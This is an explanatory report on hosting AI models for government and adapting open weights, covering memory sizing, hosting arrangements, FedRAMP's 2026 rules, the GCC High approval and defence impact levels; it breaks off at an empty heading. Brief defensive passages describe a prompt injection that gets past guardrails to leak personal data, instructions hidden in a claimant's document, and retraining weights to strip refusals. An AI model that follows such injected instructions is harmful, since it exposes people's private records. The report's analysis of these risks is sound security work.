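# Secure hosting of AI models for government and the adaptation of released model weights

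## What does it mean to host a model for government, and to adapt released weights?

Hosting an AI model means keeping a trained model on computers where people can use it. Government bodies use large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, for jobs such as summarising documents and drafting correspondence. Some agencies buy access to a model that its developer runs. Others rent computers over a network from a cloud company, or put a model on machines in their own building. This choice determines who could read what staff type and affects which security rules apply. In the United States, the best known set of rules is FedRAMP, the federal scheme for certifying cloud services.

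Adapting a model means changing what it does after its developer has released it. An outsider can do this freely only if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A state or a university can then retrain the model on its own examples. The result is a derivative, a changed version of the base model that the original developer never tested.

Suppose a state benefits agency wants a model to help write its letters. A caseworker opens a case file containing a household's income, medical notes and earlier decisions, and the model drafts a letter explaining why a payment has changed. The agency is considering a model with about 30 billion parameters (used here to mean weights) that anyone may download. Google's downloadable Gemma 4 family, for example, includes a model with 31 billion.

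### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of small processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes training as a process of correction. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Training a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file of numbers that is cheap to copy. Much of the policy trouble with released models starts from this difference in cost.

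Inference is the use of a finished model. Software splits the prompt into tokens (short pieces of words) and runs them through the weights to get a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a claimant's medical notes can pass through the model repeatedly without being stored in it. The host's logs may well record them, however, and those logs are the main privacy concern in hosting.

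For speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of an accelerator, a chip (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) that does a great many multiplications at once. That memory is often the first thing to run out. A rough estimate takes one line:

memory ≈ (number of weights × bytes per weight) + (tokens in use × memory per token)

At the usual 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the agency's 30 billion weights take up 60 gigabytes. Google estimates that its 31-billion-parameter model takes up 69.9 gigabytes, including a 20% allowance for overhead. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduces this to 34.9 gigabytes at 8 bits and 17.5 at 4 bits, usually with some loss of ability.

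The memory needed for the text can exceed the memory needed for the weights. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives figures for an older Google model with 27 billion parameters, whose weights need 64.8 gigabytes at 16 bits. Each thousand tokens of text adds about 1.4 gigabytes, so a text of 4,000 tokens adds 5.5 gigabytes, one of 32,000 adds 44, and one of 128,000 adds 176, well over twice as much as the weights. Newer models may use less memory, but the agency still has to size its machines for its longest case files and for the number of caseworkers who request a letter at the same time.

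Serving software loads the weights, queues the requests and returns the answers. The instructions for vLLM, one such program, run Google's 31-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on two A100 or H100 accelerators (Nvidia's data-centre chips), with a limit of 32,768 tokens. So the agency needs a modest server for a first trial, not a data centre. *Where LLMs Live*, a guide from ESIIL, an environmental data-science group at the University of Colorado, notes that "open models are easier to download than they are to operate." The agency also needs logins, monitoring, backups and staff who can fix the system when it breaks.

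Costs follow the same pattern. OpenAI, which gives away the weights of two models, tells users that they must pay for computing, storage and hosting. Each letter is expensive if the server is idle most of the day, and ESIIL expects a commercial service to be cheaper when use is light or comes in bursts. It advises comparing the full cost of ownership, including staff time, with the price of the service.

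### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Bengio and colleagues rank models on a scale by how much access their developers allow. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that the public can use only through an application, then models that other software can reach through an API, an interface for sending requests by code. All of these count as closed models, including those that customers can fine-tune (train further on their own examples) through the API while the developer keeps the weights.

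An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but the developer has usually kept back the training data and the training code. A fully open model also comes with these, and with no restrictions on use. With open weights alone, the benefits agency can run the model and change it, but it cannot look up what the model learned from, and it could not rebuild the model from scratch even if it had the money. It should also read the licence. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that developers increasingly write their own terms, some of which limit commercial use or the release of modified versions.

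*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release. Even if download sites take the model down, copies will survive elsewhere. No vendor can therefore take away the copy the agency depends on, but the agency has to install any fixes itself. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who choose to install it.

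### Four hosting arrangements

The agency could get its letters written under any of four arrangements. The table shows the usual position in each, though a contract can change the details.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who installs fixes | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's own service | The vendor | The vendor's systems, and its staff where the terms allow | The vendor | The vendor; customers only through tools it offers |
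| A vendor's model inside a government cloud | The cloud company, by agreement with the vendor | The cloud company's systems, and for some models its staff | The cloud company; the vendor supplies new model versions | The vendor; customers only through tools on offer |
| An open-weight model on rented machines | The institution, on the cloud company's disks | The institution; the cloud company controls the hardware underneath | The cloud company for the hardware, the institution for its software and the model | The institution |
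| An open-weight model on the institution's own or disconnected machines | The institution | The institution | The institution | The institution |

**A vendor's own service** takes the least work for an agency, which only has to open accounts to start using the model. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. In return, the agency accepts the vendor's prices and data retention policy. The vendor also decides when to replace one version of the model with another, so a prompt that produced good letters may produce different ones after the change.

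**A vendor's model inside a government cloud** is made by one company and run by another. A government cloud is a part of a commercial cloud set aside for public-sector customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that only its Bedrock team operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers.

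The cloud provider's staff may still be able to read prompts and answers. AWS's *Data retention* makes an exception for three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS keeps prompts and answers for these models for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. AWS does not pass the text on to Anthropic. Customers must agree to this in their settings before the models will work, and an organisation that forbids all retention cannot use them unless it qualifies for an exemption. AWS stores nothing for other models on the same service, including Claude Opus 4.8. A benefits agency that wants to use one of the three models on its case files therefore has to decide whether AWS staff may read those files. These are AWS's general terms for Bedrock, so an agency would still have to check what its own region and contract provide.

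**Running an open-weight model on rented machines** changes the division of responsibility again. The cloud company looks after the buildings, disks and network, while the customer, as TechTarget explains, is generally responsible for the operating system, the software on top of it and the data. Microsoft also makes the customer responsible for the model when the customer brings its own. If somebody finds a vulnerability in the serving software, the agency has to learn about it and install the patch. An intermediate option, which Cooley describes as managed inference, is for a company to run the open-weight model on its own infrastructure and sell access to it. The agency then has something close to the second arrangement, with a contract and a support desk, but another firm handles its prompts.

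An institution that hosts a model **on its own machines** does all the work itself. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* puts its share of responsibility for security and compliance at 100 percent. The advantage is that case files never have to leave the building. Tse and colleagues list local deployment for sensitive data, or for places without reliable internet, among the main benefits of open weights. Some institutions also disconnect the machines from all outside networks. Prompts then can't leak over those networks, but someone has to carry in every update by hand, and the model's developer won't notice if the model misbehaves.

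### What the provider carries, and what comes with the file

For hosting, security means confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only people with a right to information can read it. For the agency, this covers case files, prompts, draft letters and, if they are secret, the model's weights. Closed weights are secret and valuable. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model without oversight, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. The weights of a published base model are not secret, but a derivative that the agency has trained on real letters might reveal confidential information, since models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text.

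Integrity means that nobody has altered the system without authority. The server has to load the file the agency approved, and the caseworker has to see the letter the model produced. Availability means that the system works when people need it, including the week when the annual notices go out and every caseworker is using it.

A model on a perfectly secure system can still draft a letter that insults a claimant or invents an appeal deadline. Safeguards are meant to prevent harmful output by making the model refuse or avoid it. Some are trained into the weights, and others are filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. The invented deadline is an ordinary error, which a caseworker has to catch by reading the letter before it is posted.

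The provider of a hosted service does most of the security work and supplies the safeguards. Microsoft builds safety systems into its hosted AI products and leaves the customer to manage accounts, data and staff conduct. It recommends that organisations start with finished products and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the finished products, but the advice is probably right as a starting point for an agency with a small technical staff.

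Downloaded weights come without most of this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that some users of the open weights would need extra safeguards to match the protections in the company's hosted service. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could not revoke access if attackers retrained the models to get round their refusals. According to the law firm Cooley, an organisation that hosts a model itself takes on responsibilities including access controls, usage monitoring, content safeguards and the handling of vulnerabilities. The firm adds that the organisation may have no provider to compensate it when the output is inaccurate or discriminatory.

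A worked case in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) shows how much moves. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project that writes security guidance, and its framework wants exactly one accountable party for each component of a system. In the case, an attacker feeds a chatbot instructions that get past its guardrails (a prompt injection), and personal data leaks out of a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability like this:

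- The model's developer answers for how easily the model gives way to such instructions, and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform company answers for isolating one customer's processes from another's.
- The application's builder answers for checking inputs and limiting which data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying its data and for having a plan when something goes wrong.

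If the benefits agency buys a finished letter-drafting service, it has only the last of these duties. If it downloads a model, builds its own application and runs both on its own servers, it has the last three. The first nominally stays with the developer, but the developer may have no contract with the agency and cannot install a fix on the agency's servers.

Adaptation can affect even that first duty, which is why hosting and adaptation are hard to treat separately. The same weights file lets the agency retrain the model and run it in its own building, where the case files can stay. CoSAI treats an organisation as an application developer if it uses a model unchanged or customises it lightly, for example through retrieval, which means giving the model relevant documents along with the question. An organisation that tunes a model falls under "model provider", a role whose duties include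 testing the model's safety and documenting where it came from. If the agency fine-tunes its model on five thousand old letters, the developer's published test results no longer describe the weights on the agency's server. CoSAI's definition covers modifying models "for distribution", so an agency that keeps its derivative to itself is a borderline case. But only the agency has the new weights, so nobody else will test them if it doesn't.

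## What must a cloud AI service show before a federal agency may use it?

If the agency with the benefit letters is federal and its caseworkers want to use a chatbot that a company runs on its own cloud, household incomes and medical notes would pass through the company's computers. FedRAMP, which is part of the General Services Administration (GSA, the government's purchasing and property agency), decides whether the cloud service meets common security requirements. An official at the benefits agency decides whether to accept the risk of using it for this particular job and, if so, signs an authorization to operate (ATO). Caseworkers can't log in until that official has signed, even if the vendor advertises its FedRAMP status.

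### From the law to a list of controls

An agency remains responsible for protecting its case files even when it picks a certified cloud service. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the agency's head must protect information in proportion to the harm that its loss or misuse would cause, even when the information is on a contractor's computers. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) cites the same part of federal law, White House policy and a federal standard called FIPS 200 as a basis for each agency's review of a cloud service.

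Another standard, FIPS 199, has a scale for the harm. The agency considers what would happen if it lost the confidentiality, the integrity or the availability of the information. It rates each loss as low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm). Under FIPS 200, the worst of the three ratings sets the level of the whole system:

impact level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

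Leaked medical notes or a tampered letter could seriously harm a claimant, so the agency might rate both losses moderate. It might rate an outage low, because caseworkers would write the letters themselves if the chatbot went down for a day. The system as a whole would then be moderate, the highest of the three ratings. A system with the names of protected witnesses would probably be high, even if an outage did little harm.

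The level determines which controls the system needs. A control is a single safeguard from SP 800-53, a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Controls can be technical, such as a limit on failed log-in attempts, or administrative, such as a written access policy or a record of who has had security training. Even the shortest control list on FedRAMP's older route includes all of these, along with controls on remote access and training about insider threats (FedRAMP, 2026).

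### One assessment for every agency

An agency can't inspect a commercial data centre and check hundreds of controls for every product it wants. Before 2011, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. The Obama administration created FedRAMP so that every agency could reuse a single assessment of a provider. The results appear on a public list, the FedRAMP Marketplace. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022 and told agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their own decisions. According to FedRAMP's summary, a July 2024 White House memo, M-24-15, called for a much larger Marketplace, new routes onto it and more automation.

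FedRAMP now calls its own finding a "certification". It used to call it an "authorization", which was easy to confuse with an agency's authorization to operate (ATO). *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), an overview by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives this confusion as the reason for the change. The two decisions can easily differ. A certified chatbot might get an ATO for drafting press releases but be refused one for case files, because the agency's official also has to consider which data staff will enter, who gets an account and how the agency has set up the service.

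FedRAMP covers only cloud services. If an agency runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no cloud provider to certify, but the agency still needs an ATO and must itself show that all the controls are in place. If it runs the model on rented machines, the cloud company's certification covers the lower layers and the agency accounts for the rest. Defence work has additional impact levels, and many states use a similar scheme called GovRAMP.

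### Classes and routes under the 2026 rules

On 24 June 2026 FedRAMP issued its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which replace a large collection of narrative guidance with individual rules that use "must", "should" and "may". They have applied to new certifications on the newer route, 20x, since 4 July 2026. They apply to existing certifications and new ones on the older route, Rev5, from 1 January 2027, with some grace periods running into June. According to a FedRAMP notice (2026), the rules end on 31 December 2028.

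The rules sort services into four certification classes. The table combines the main requirements, but the figures for automated checks and history apply only on the 20x route.

| Class | Older level | New independent assessment | Automated checks per indicator | History of results | First incident report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | Optional | Optional | Optional | 6 hours to 1 business day (recommended) |
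| B | Low | Required | 1 (recommended) | Recommended | 6 hours to 1 business day |
| C | Moderate | Required | 2 | 6 months | 1 hour to 1 business day |
| D | High | Required | 4 | 18 months | 15 minutes to 1 hour |

Class A is for companies that intend to move up later. An applicant must have completed another security review in the past 12 months, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit (a common commercial audit of a company's controls over time), a GovRAMP assessment or an older type of FedRAMP assessment. It must also explain how it handles seven basic matters, including logging changes and restricting network traffic. These requirements provide little evidence for a service that will hold medical notes. In classes B to D, a FedRAMP-recognised assessor must have examined the service within the past three months, and the provider must have checked its application package within the past seven days.

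On the Rev5 route, the provider documents how it meets each control on the list for its class. In the traditional version it also needs a sponsor, an agency that has already completed its own ATO and sent FedRAMP the signed letter. The agency therefore accepts the risk before FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service. The 2026 rules also allow Rev5 certification without a sponsor. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications, with or without a sponsor, on 11 June 2027, but providers already certified that way can continue under the new rules.

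The 20x route, which GSA announced in March 2025, does not require an agency sponsor. FedRAMP opened it to class B and C applicants on 31 August 2026, according to *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026) by Coalfire, a firm that assesses cloud providers. This helps young AI companies with no federal customers, which no longer have to persuade an agency to sponsor them.

### Key Security Indicators

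Providers on the 20x route must show security outcomes, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. One, in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), is "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored." Others cover passwordless sign-in, recovery from failures, and monitoring third-party software for vulnerabilities. FedRAMP links most indicators to related NIST controls, so the security requirements have changed less than how providers prove they meet them.

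Under the sign-in indicator, for example, a provider should use secure passwordless methods where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with a second factor that resists phishing. A Rev5 applicant might describe its sign-in policy in a document, and an assessor would examine a sample of accounts. On the 20x route, a script could fetch the list of accounts every hour and flag any that still accept a password alone. Another could try to log in to a test account with only a password and confirm that the attempt fails. Class C requires at least two automated methods like these for each indicator, and class D requires at least four. The provider keeps the results, so a reviewer can see whether the protection was in place all year or only during the week of the assessment.

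The count of methods is a crude measure, though, because FedRAMP doesn't require the methods to be independent. Two scripts that read the same faulty account list could both pass. The history requirement also has an exception: a provider too new to have 6 or 18 months of results needs only to have the mechanisms in place and agree to meet the requirement. Many AI services are young enough to need this exception, so their first federal customers will have little history to look at.

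After certification, the provider reports to FedRAMP and its agency customers every quarter. The report lists the vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept, its major changes, any incidents and the agencies that use the service directly. For the older route, these reports replace monthly submissions, which FedRAMP describes as "artifact-heavy".

### When something goes wrong

An incident is reportable if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The reporting deadlines in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) depend on the certification class and a severity rating from N1 to N5. N1 means a minimal effect on one or more agencies, N3 means a disruptive effect on one agency, and N5 means a debilitating effect on more than one. A provider that doesn't rate an incident promptly must treat it as N5.

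If a software fault lets another customer read the benefits agency's prompts, and the provider rates the effect as disruptive, the reporting deadlines depend on the service's class. In class C, the provider must send a first report within one hour, updates every six hours, and a final report within six hours of recovery. In class B, it has six hours for the first report, sends daily updates on business days, and has three business days for the final report. The 15-minute deadline applies only to class D incidents rated N3 or higher. These times start once the provider identifies the incident as reportable, and FedRAMP asks only that it do so "promptly".

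Previously, providers had to report every incident within an hour, so many now have more time. Outages follow a separate procedure, in which the provider shows the service's availability on a status page. If the chatbot invents an appeal deadline, the provider probably has nothing to report, since nobody has leaked or altered the agency's data.

### When the provider changes the model

FedRAMP divides significant changes to a certified service into three kinds, each with its own notice period. Moving a service to a different certification class requires a new assessment instead. The examples below come from FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

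| Kind of change | Examples | Notice to FedRAMP and agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, extra capacity, new firewall settings | None |
| Adaptive | A difficult software upgrade; adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre; a new AI capability that affects federal data differently, such as training on it | 30 and 10 business days before starting, 5 after finishing, and 5 after verification |

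Agencies used to have more say over changes to a service. Under the older process in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, the provider and the agency's authorizing official first met to discuss a change, and the provider engaged an assessor unless they agreed that the change was routine. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) defends the switch to notices as a way to reduce agencies' work and get them new capabilities "without undue delay". The argument has some merit for AI, because a model can be out of date within months and the newer one may be safer.

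The provider might replace the model behind the chatbot with a new version, changing only the weights and leaving the buildings, accounts and storage as they were. Something similar happened when OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to ChatGPT Enterprise.

Replacing a model fits best in FedRAMP's adaptive category, because of the example about adding models. If it is classified that way, the agency may learn about the new model two weeks after its caseworkers started using it. But unlike the addition in the example, a replacement also removes the old model, so the agency can't go back to it if its prompts stop working.

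A provider could also argue that it doesn't have to give notice of a model update. FedRAMP's routine category includes normal improvements made in a regular development cycle, and a company that updates its model every few weeks might put the updates there. It might also decide that the change isn't significant, since Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture" of the system. An update that makes the model worse at writing letters may leave the security posture unchanged if the model runs on the same servers.

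The agency could argue that the change is transformative, and therefore requires 30 business days' notice, if the new model handles data differently. For example, AWS keeps prompts sent to three Anthropic models for possible human review, so switching to one of them would affect federal data in a new way. So would switching to a new version that sends questions to an outside search company.

The rules settle how to classify a change when the data goes somewhere new or becomes training material, and they point towards "adaptive" when a provider adds a model and changes nothing else. When a provider simply replaces one model with another, the rules leave much of the decision to the provider, which classifies its own changes. A draft that FedRAMP published in May 2025 made the provider "solely responsible" for that classification. The final rules require the provider to keep records of its reasoning,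 which FedRAMP can demand to see. FedRAMP can also require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance.

Even a prompt notice may not help the agency much. It must include a summary of the effect on customers and a copy of the business or security impact analysis, but it doesn't have to include results from tests of the model's answers. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, from the 20x pilot, tells agency officials to account for the risk of such changes when they authorize a service. In practice, an official who signs an ATO for a chatbot is also accepting models that don't exist yet. An agency that wants advance warning, or a month with both versions available, should require that in its contract.

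### The priority track for chatbots

Federal demand for chatbots ran ahead of this system. On 12 August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the heads of technology at federal agencies, urgently asked FedRAMP to put conversational AI at the front of the queue. FedRAMP agreed within a week. Under the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published on 18 August, a service had to be a conversational AI product for routine use by federal workers, and its provider had to meet five conditions:

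- It offers business features such as single sign-on, automatic management of accounts, access according to a user's role, and live usage statistics.
- It guarantees the separation and protection of customer data. If a model trains on a customer's data, nothing the model has learned from it may leave that customer's environment without permission.
- It can show demand from at least five of the large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, or has a specific recommendation from the CIO Council.
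- It sells through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, the government's standing catalogue of contracts.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of joining the track.

The condition on data matters most for the case files. It allows training on them only if the results stay with the agency, so what one agency's claimants have disclosed should not appear in answers to another customer. This depends on the provider's guarantee, and the criteria include no test for whether a model has memorised any of the data. The other four conditions concern convenience, demand, purchasing and speed.

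GSA presented the track as part of the administration's plan to spread AI through government, and said 20x cut the time to authorization from months to a few weeks. It also acknowledged that the push for speed would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list, with a plan to reach the Low level by early November 2025.

A year later, most of the well-known AI services still had only pilot certifications. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November 2026 that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a 20x class C certification that fully complied with the new rules. The certification covers Perplexity's business product and API platform. ChatGPT had a class C pilot certification, and Google's Gemini for Government had a class B pilot certification. Anthropic was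 among nearly 100 listings that had begun the process. Seven services had a full class A certification, and none had a full 20x certification at class B or D.

A pilot certification predates the Consolidated Rules, so it doesn't show that the service meets the full requirements in the table above. Since 21 October the Marketplace has labelled these certifications as pilots. They were due to last 12 months, but FedRAMP has removed that limit and now asks holders to show progress towards meeting the full rules.

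The rules were still changing in late 2026. FedRAMP's (2026) changelog lists proposed requirements for a class D pilot, from October, and a class G pilot for services that government bodies run themselves, from 16 November. Since 2 November, Marketplace pages have listed the outside services that a product depends on and shown which have their own certification. This is useful for AI products because a chatbot's seller may send prompts to another company's model.

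### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation into how FedRAMP approved Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of services that includes email and is meant for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information. The investigation drew on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

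The Justice Department did its own review of Microsoft's GCC High and authorized it in early 2020, which put it on the Marketplace as a product under review. Other agencies could then start using it during FedRAMP's own review. FedRAMP's staff wanted diagrams showing where data is encrypted and decrypted as it travels between servers. They started with the email service as a trial, but according to the former reviewers, they never got the detail they needed even for that. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions. FedRAMP then ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

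Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package. The team found problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that several agencies already depended on the product and that a refusal would have disrupted them.

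Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and has since met the conditions. Its liaison with FedRAMP told ProPublica that nobody had set a standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. ProPublica doesn't report a breach resulting from the gaps. Its evidence shows that reviewers couldn't tell whether the product was secure, not that it was insecure. But FedRAMP certified the product without resolving that question, which certification is meant to do.

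ProPublica also looked at the assessors, whom the provider hires and pays. FedRAMP knew that this might discourage criticism and encouraged assessors to pass on concerns privately. A former reviewer said that in 2020 two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. Coalfire didn't answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and disputed that its talks with FedRAMP were a back channel. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disagreed with.

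GSA replied that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations, and that auditors should put any problems in their formal findings. This answer is unconvincing, because FedRAMP would not have needed to ask for private findings if the formal ones had been enough.

GSA also pointed to "significant reforms" since GCC High arrived in 2020. Several of the 2026 rules relate to what went wrong. A provider must now apply in its own name and is responsible for the accuracy of everything in its package. Previously, an assessor could apply on its behalf. FedRAMP has also become more willing to threaten revocation. New rules on evaluating and reporting vulnerabilities become mandatory on 7 December 2026. A provider that doesn't follow them can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice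 to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

Cloud providers still pay their own assessors, which gives the assessors an incentive to please them. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that providers report what they spend on assessments, and Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* traces the proposal to an instruction from Congress. Reporting would reveal the size of the fees without removing the incentive. Automated checks help more because they don't rely on a paid assessor's judgment, but the provider writes the scripts. These checks also work best on parts of a system that somebody has already mapped, and FedRAMP had trouble with GCC High because it couldn't get such a map.

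The 20x route could prevent the other failure, in which agencies came to depend on a product before FedRAMP had reached a verdict. A provider needs no sponsor, so it can get certified before it has any federal customers. But agencies are already coming to depend on chatbots. FedRAMP has written, in a passage that Will quotes, that pilot-certified products "have already seen wide-scale usage across government". Revoking one of those certifications would now disrupt many offices, just as refusing GCC High would have. Low introductory prices add to the dependence. In a second article in April 2026, ProPublica noted that agencies could get ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents, and warned that leaving might be costly once the prices rise.

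The White House and GSA have described FedRAMP's job differently. The 2024 White House memo called for an expert programme able to "analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. With about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, FedRAMP could do little more for the thousands of services it hopes to certify. The official who signs the ATO must then judge whether the service is secure enough. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so that official may be relying on the same provider and paid assessor as everyone else.

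### What certification does not test

FedRAMP's Key Security Indicators cover staff training, change management, networks, accounts, incident response, logging, inventories, recovery, suppliers and configuration. None of them concerns whether the model gives accurate answers, treats claimants fairly or has safeguards that work. NIST is developing AI-specific additions to its control catalogue, but the FedRAMP classes don't depend on them.

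Some ordinary controls limit the damage a misbehaving model can do. If an attacker hides instructions in a document a claimant submits, and the model follows them, strict access limits may stop it from opening anyone else's file, and the logs may show what happened. But the provider can meet every indicator even if its model follows such instructions every time.

Certification also leaves some questions about data open. FedRAMP has an indicator for deleting unwanted federal data when an agency asks, for example after someone pastes in a file by mistake, but it is optional and depends on the customer's agreement with the provider. The agency has to read that agreement to learn how long the provider keeps prompts and who may see them.

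Before signing, the agency's official would do well to have caseworkers run the chatbot on a few hundred closed cases and compare its letters with the ones the agency sent. The caseworkers should check the appeal deadlines in particular, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. FedRAMP doesn't require the provider to run this test, so a chatbot that gets one deadline in twenty wrong could still hold a class D certification.

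## Which further rules come with the data, from defence secrets to student records?

FedRAMP does not apply when an institution runs a model on its own machines, but the rules that come with the data still do. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires a state benefits office to give federal tax records much the same protection whether the office copies them onto its own server or sends them to a commercial chatbot. Police records, defence information, medical files and student files have their own rules. Lawmakers and agencies wrote most of these rules before offices used language models, so the rules explain how to protect a record but not what becomes of it once a model has trained on it.

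### Defence data and the impact levels

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, sorts data in the cloud by impact level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which authorises clouds for the department, sets out the requirements in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Much of the guide concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings of military equipment. CUI isn't secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it.

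| Impact level | Data it admits | FedRAMP starting point | Who shares the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified data | Moderate (now class C) | Anyone, over the internet |
| 4 | CUI | Moderate plus defence controls, or High | Mostly governments and the companies that support them |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified national security systems | High (now class D) plus defence controls | Federal agencies and contractors working for them |
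| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | High plus defence controls and controls for classified systems | Federal users on Secret networks, on dedicated infrastructure |

Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because DISA merged them into Levels 2 and 4, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a page by Knox Systems, which sells pre-authorised hosting. The page also reports that DISA issued a newer edition of the guide in December 2025, with the same four levels.

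A cloud service with FedRAMP Moderate can take level 2 data without further assessment of its controls. From level 4 upwards, part of the department must sponsor the service, an assessor tests the extra defence controls, and DISA issues a provisional authorization. The official responsible for the particular job then signs an ATO, as in a civilian agency. A provisional authorization covers one service, not the whole company, so a chatbot that runs on an authorised cloud still needs its own.

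DISA evaluates availability only against the FedRAMP baseline, so a command that couldn't operate during an outage has to write its availability needs into the contract. DISA also wants six months' notice before a provider changes ownership, which gives users time to retrieve their data.

The department's chatbot site, GenAI.mil, operates at level 5. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that staff may use with CUI, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. On 31 August 2026 the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the same level. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported more than 1.7 million users in a workforce of over 3 million. An officer can paste a controlled maintenance report into one of these chatbots, but not a report classified as Secret.

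### Classified systems

A level 6 cloud must be physically separate from the provider's other infrastructure, and only a company under contract to a federal department may offer one. If the machines are on the company's premises, the building and its systems must also meet the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, which governs classified material held by contractors. An independent assessor examines the service. DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then review the assessor's report together before DISA grants a provisional authorisation. A military branch that owns the machines does not need the provisional authorisation, and its own official grants the ATO. AWS lists a Secret Region at level 6, separate from the GovCloud regions it offers at levels 4 and 5.

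In May 2026 the Department of War announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would deploy AI at "IL6 and IL7". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) describes level 7 as covering top secret data. DISA's January 2025 guide has no level 7 and refers users with data above Secret to clouds approved by the intelligence community. The announcement is weak evidence that the companies' models were running on classified networks. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorization, and Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks*, found no launch date.

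Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was already on classified networks as part of Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir. But the administration had since tried to ban Anthropic from government work, and the department had called the company a supply chain risk and planned to phase out its products within six months. A user who had met every security requirement for Claude could still lose access to it for reasons unrelated to hosting.

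### The AI security section of the 2026 defence act

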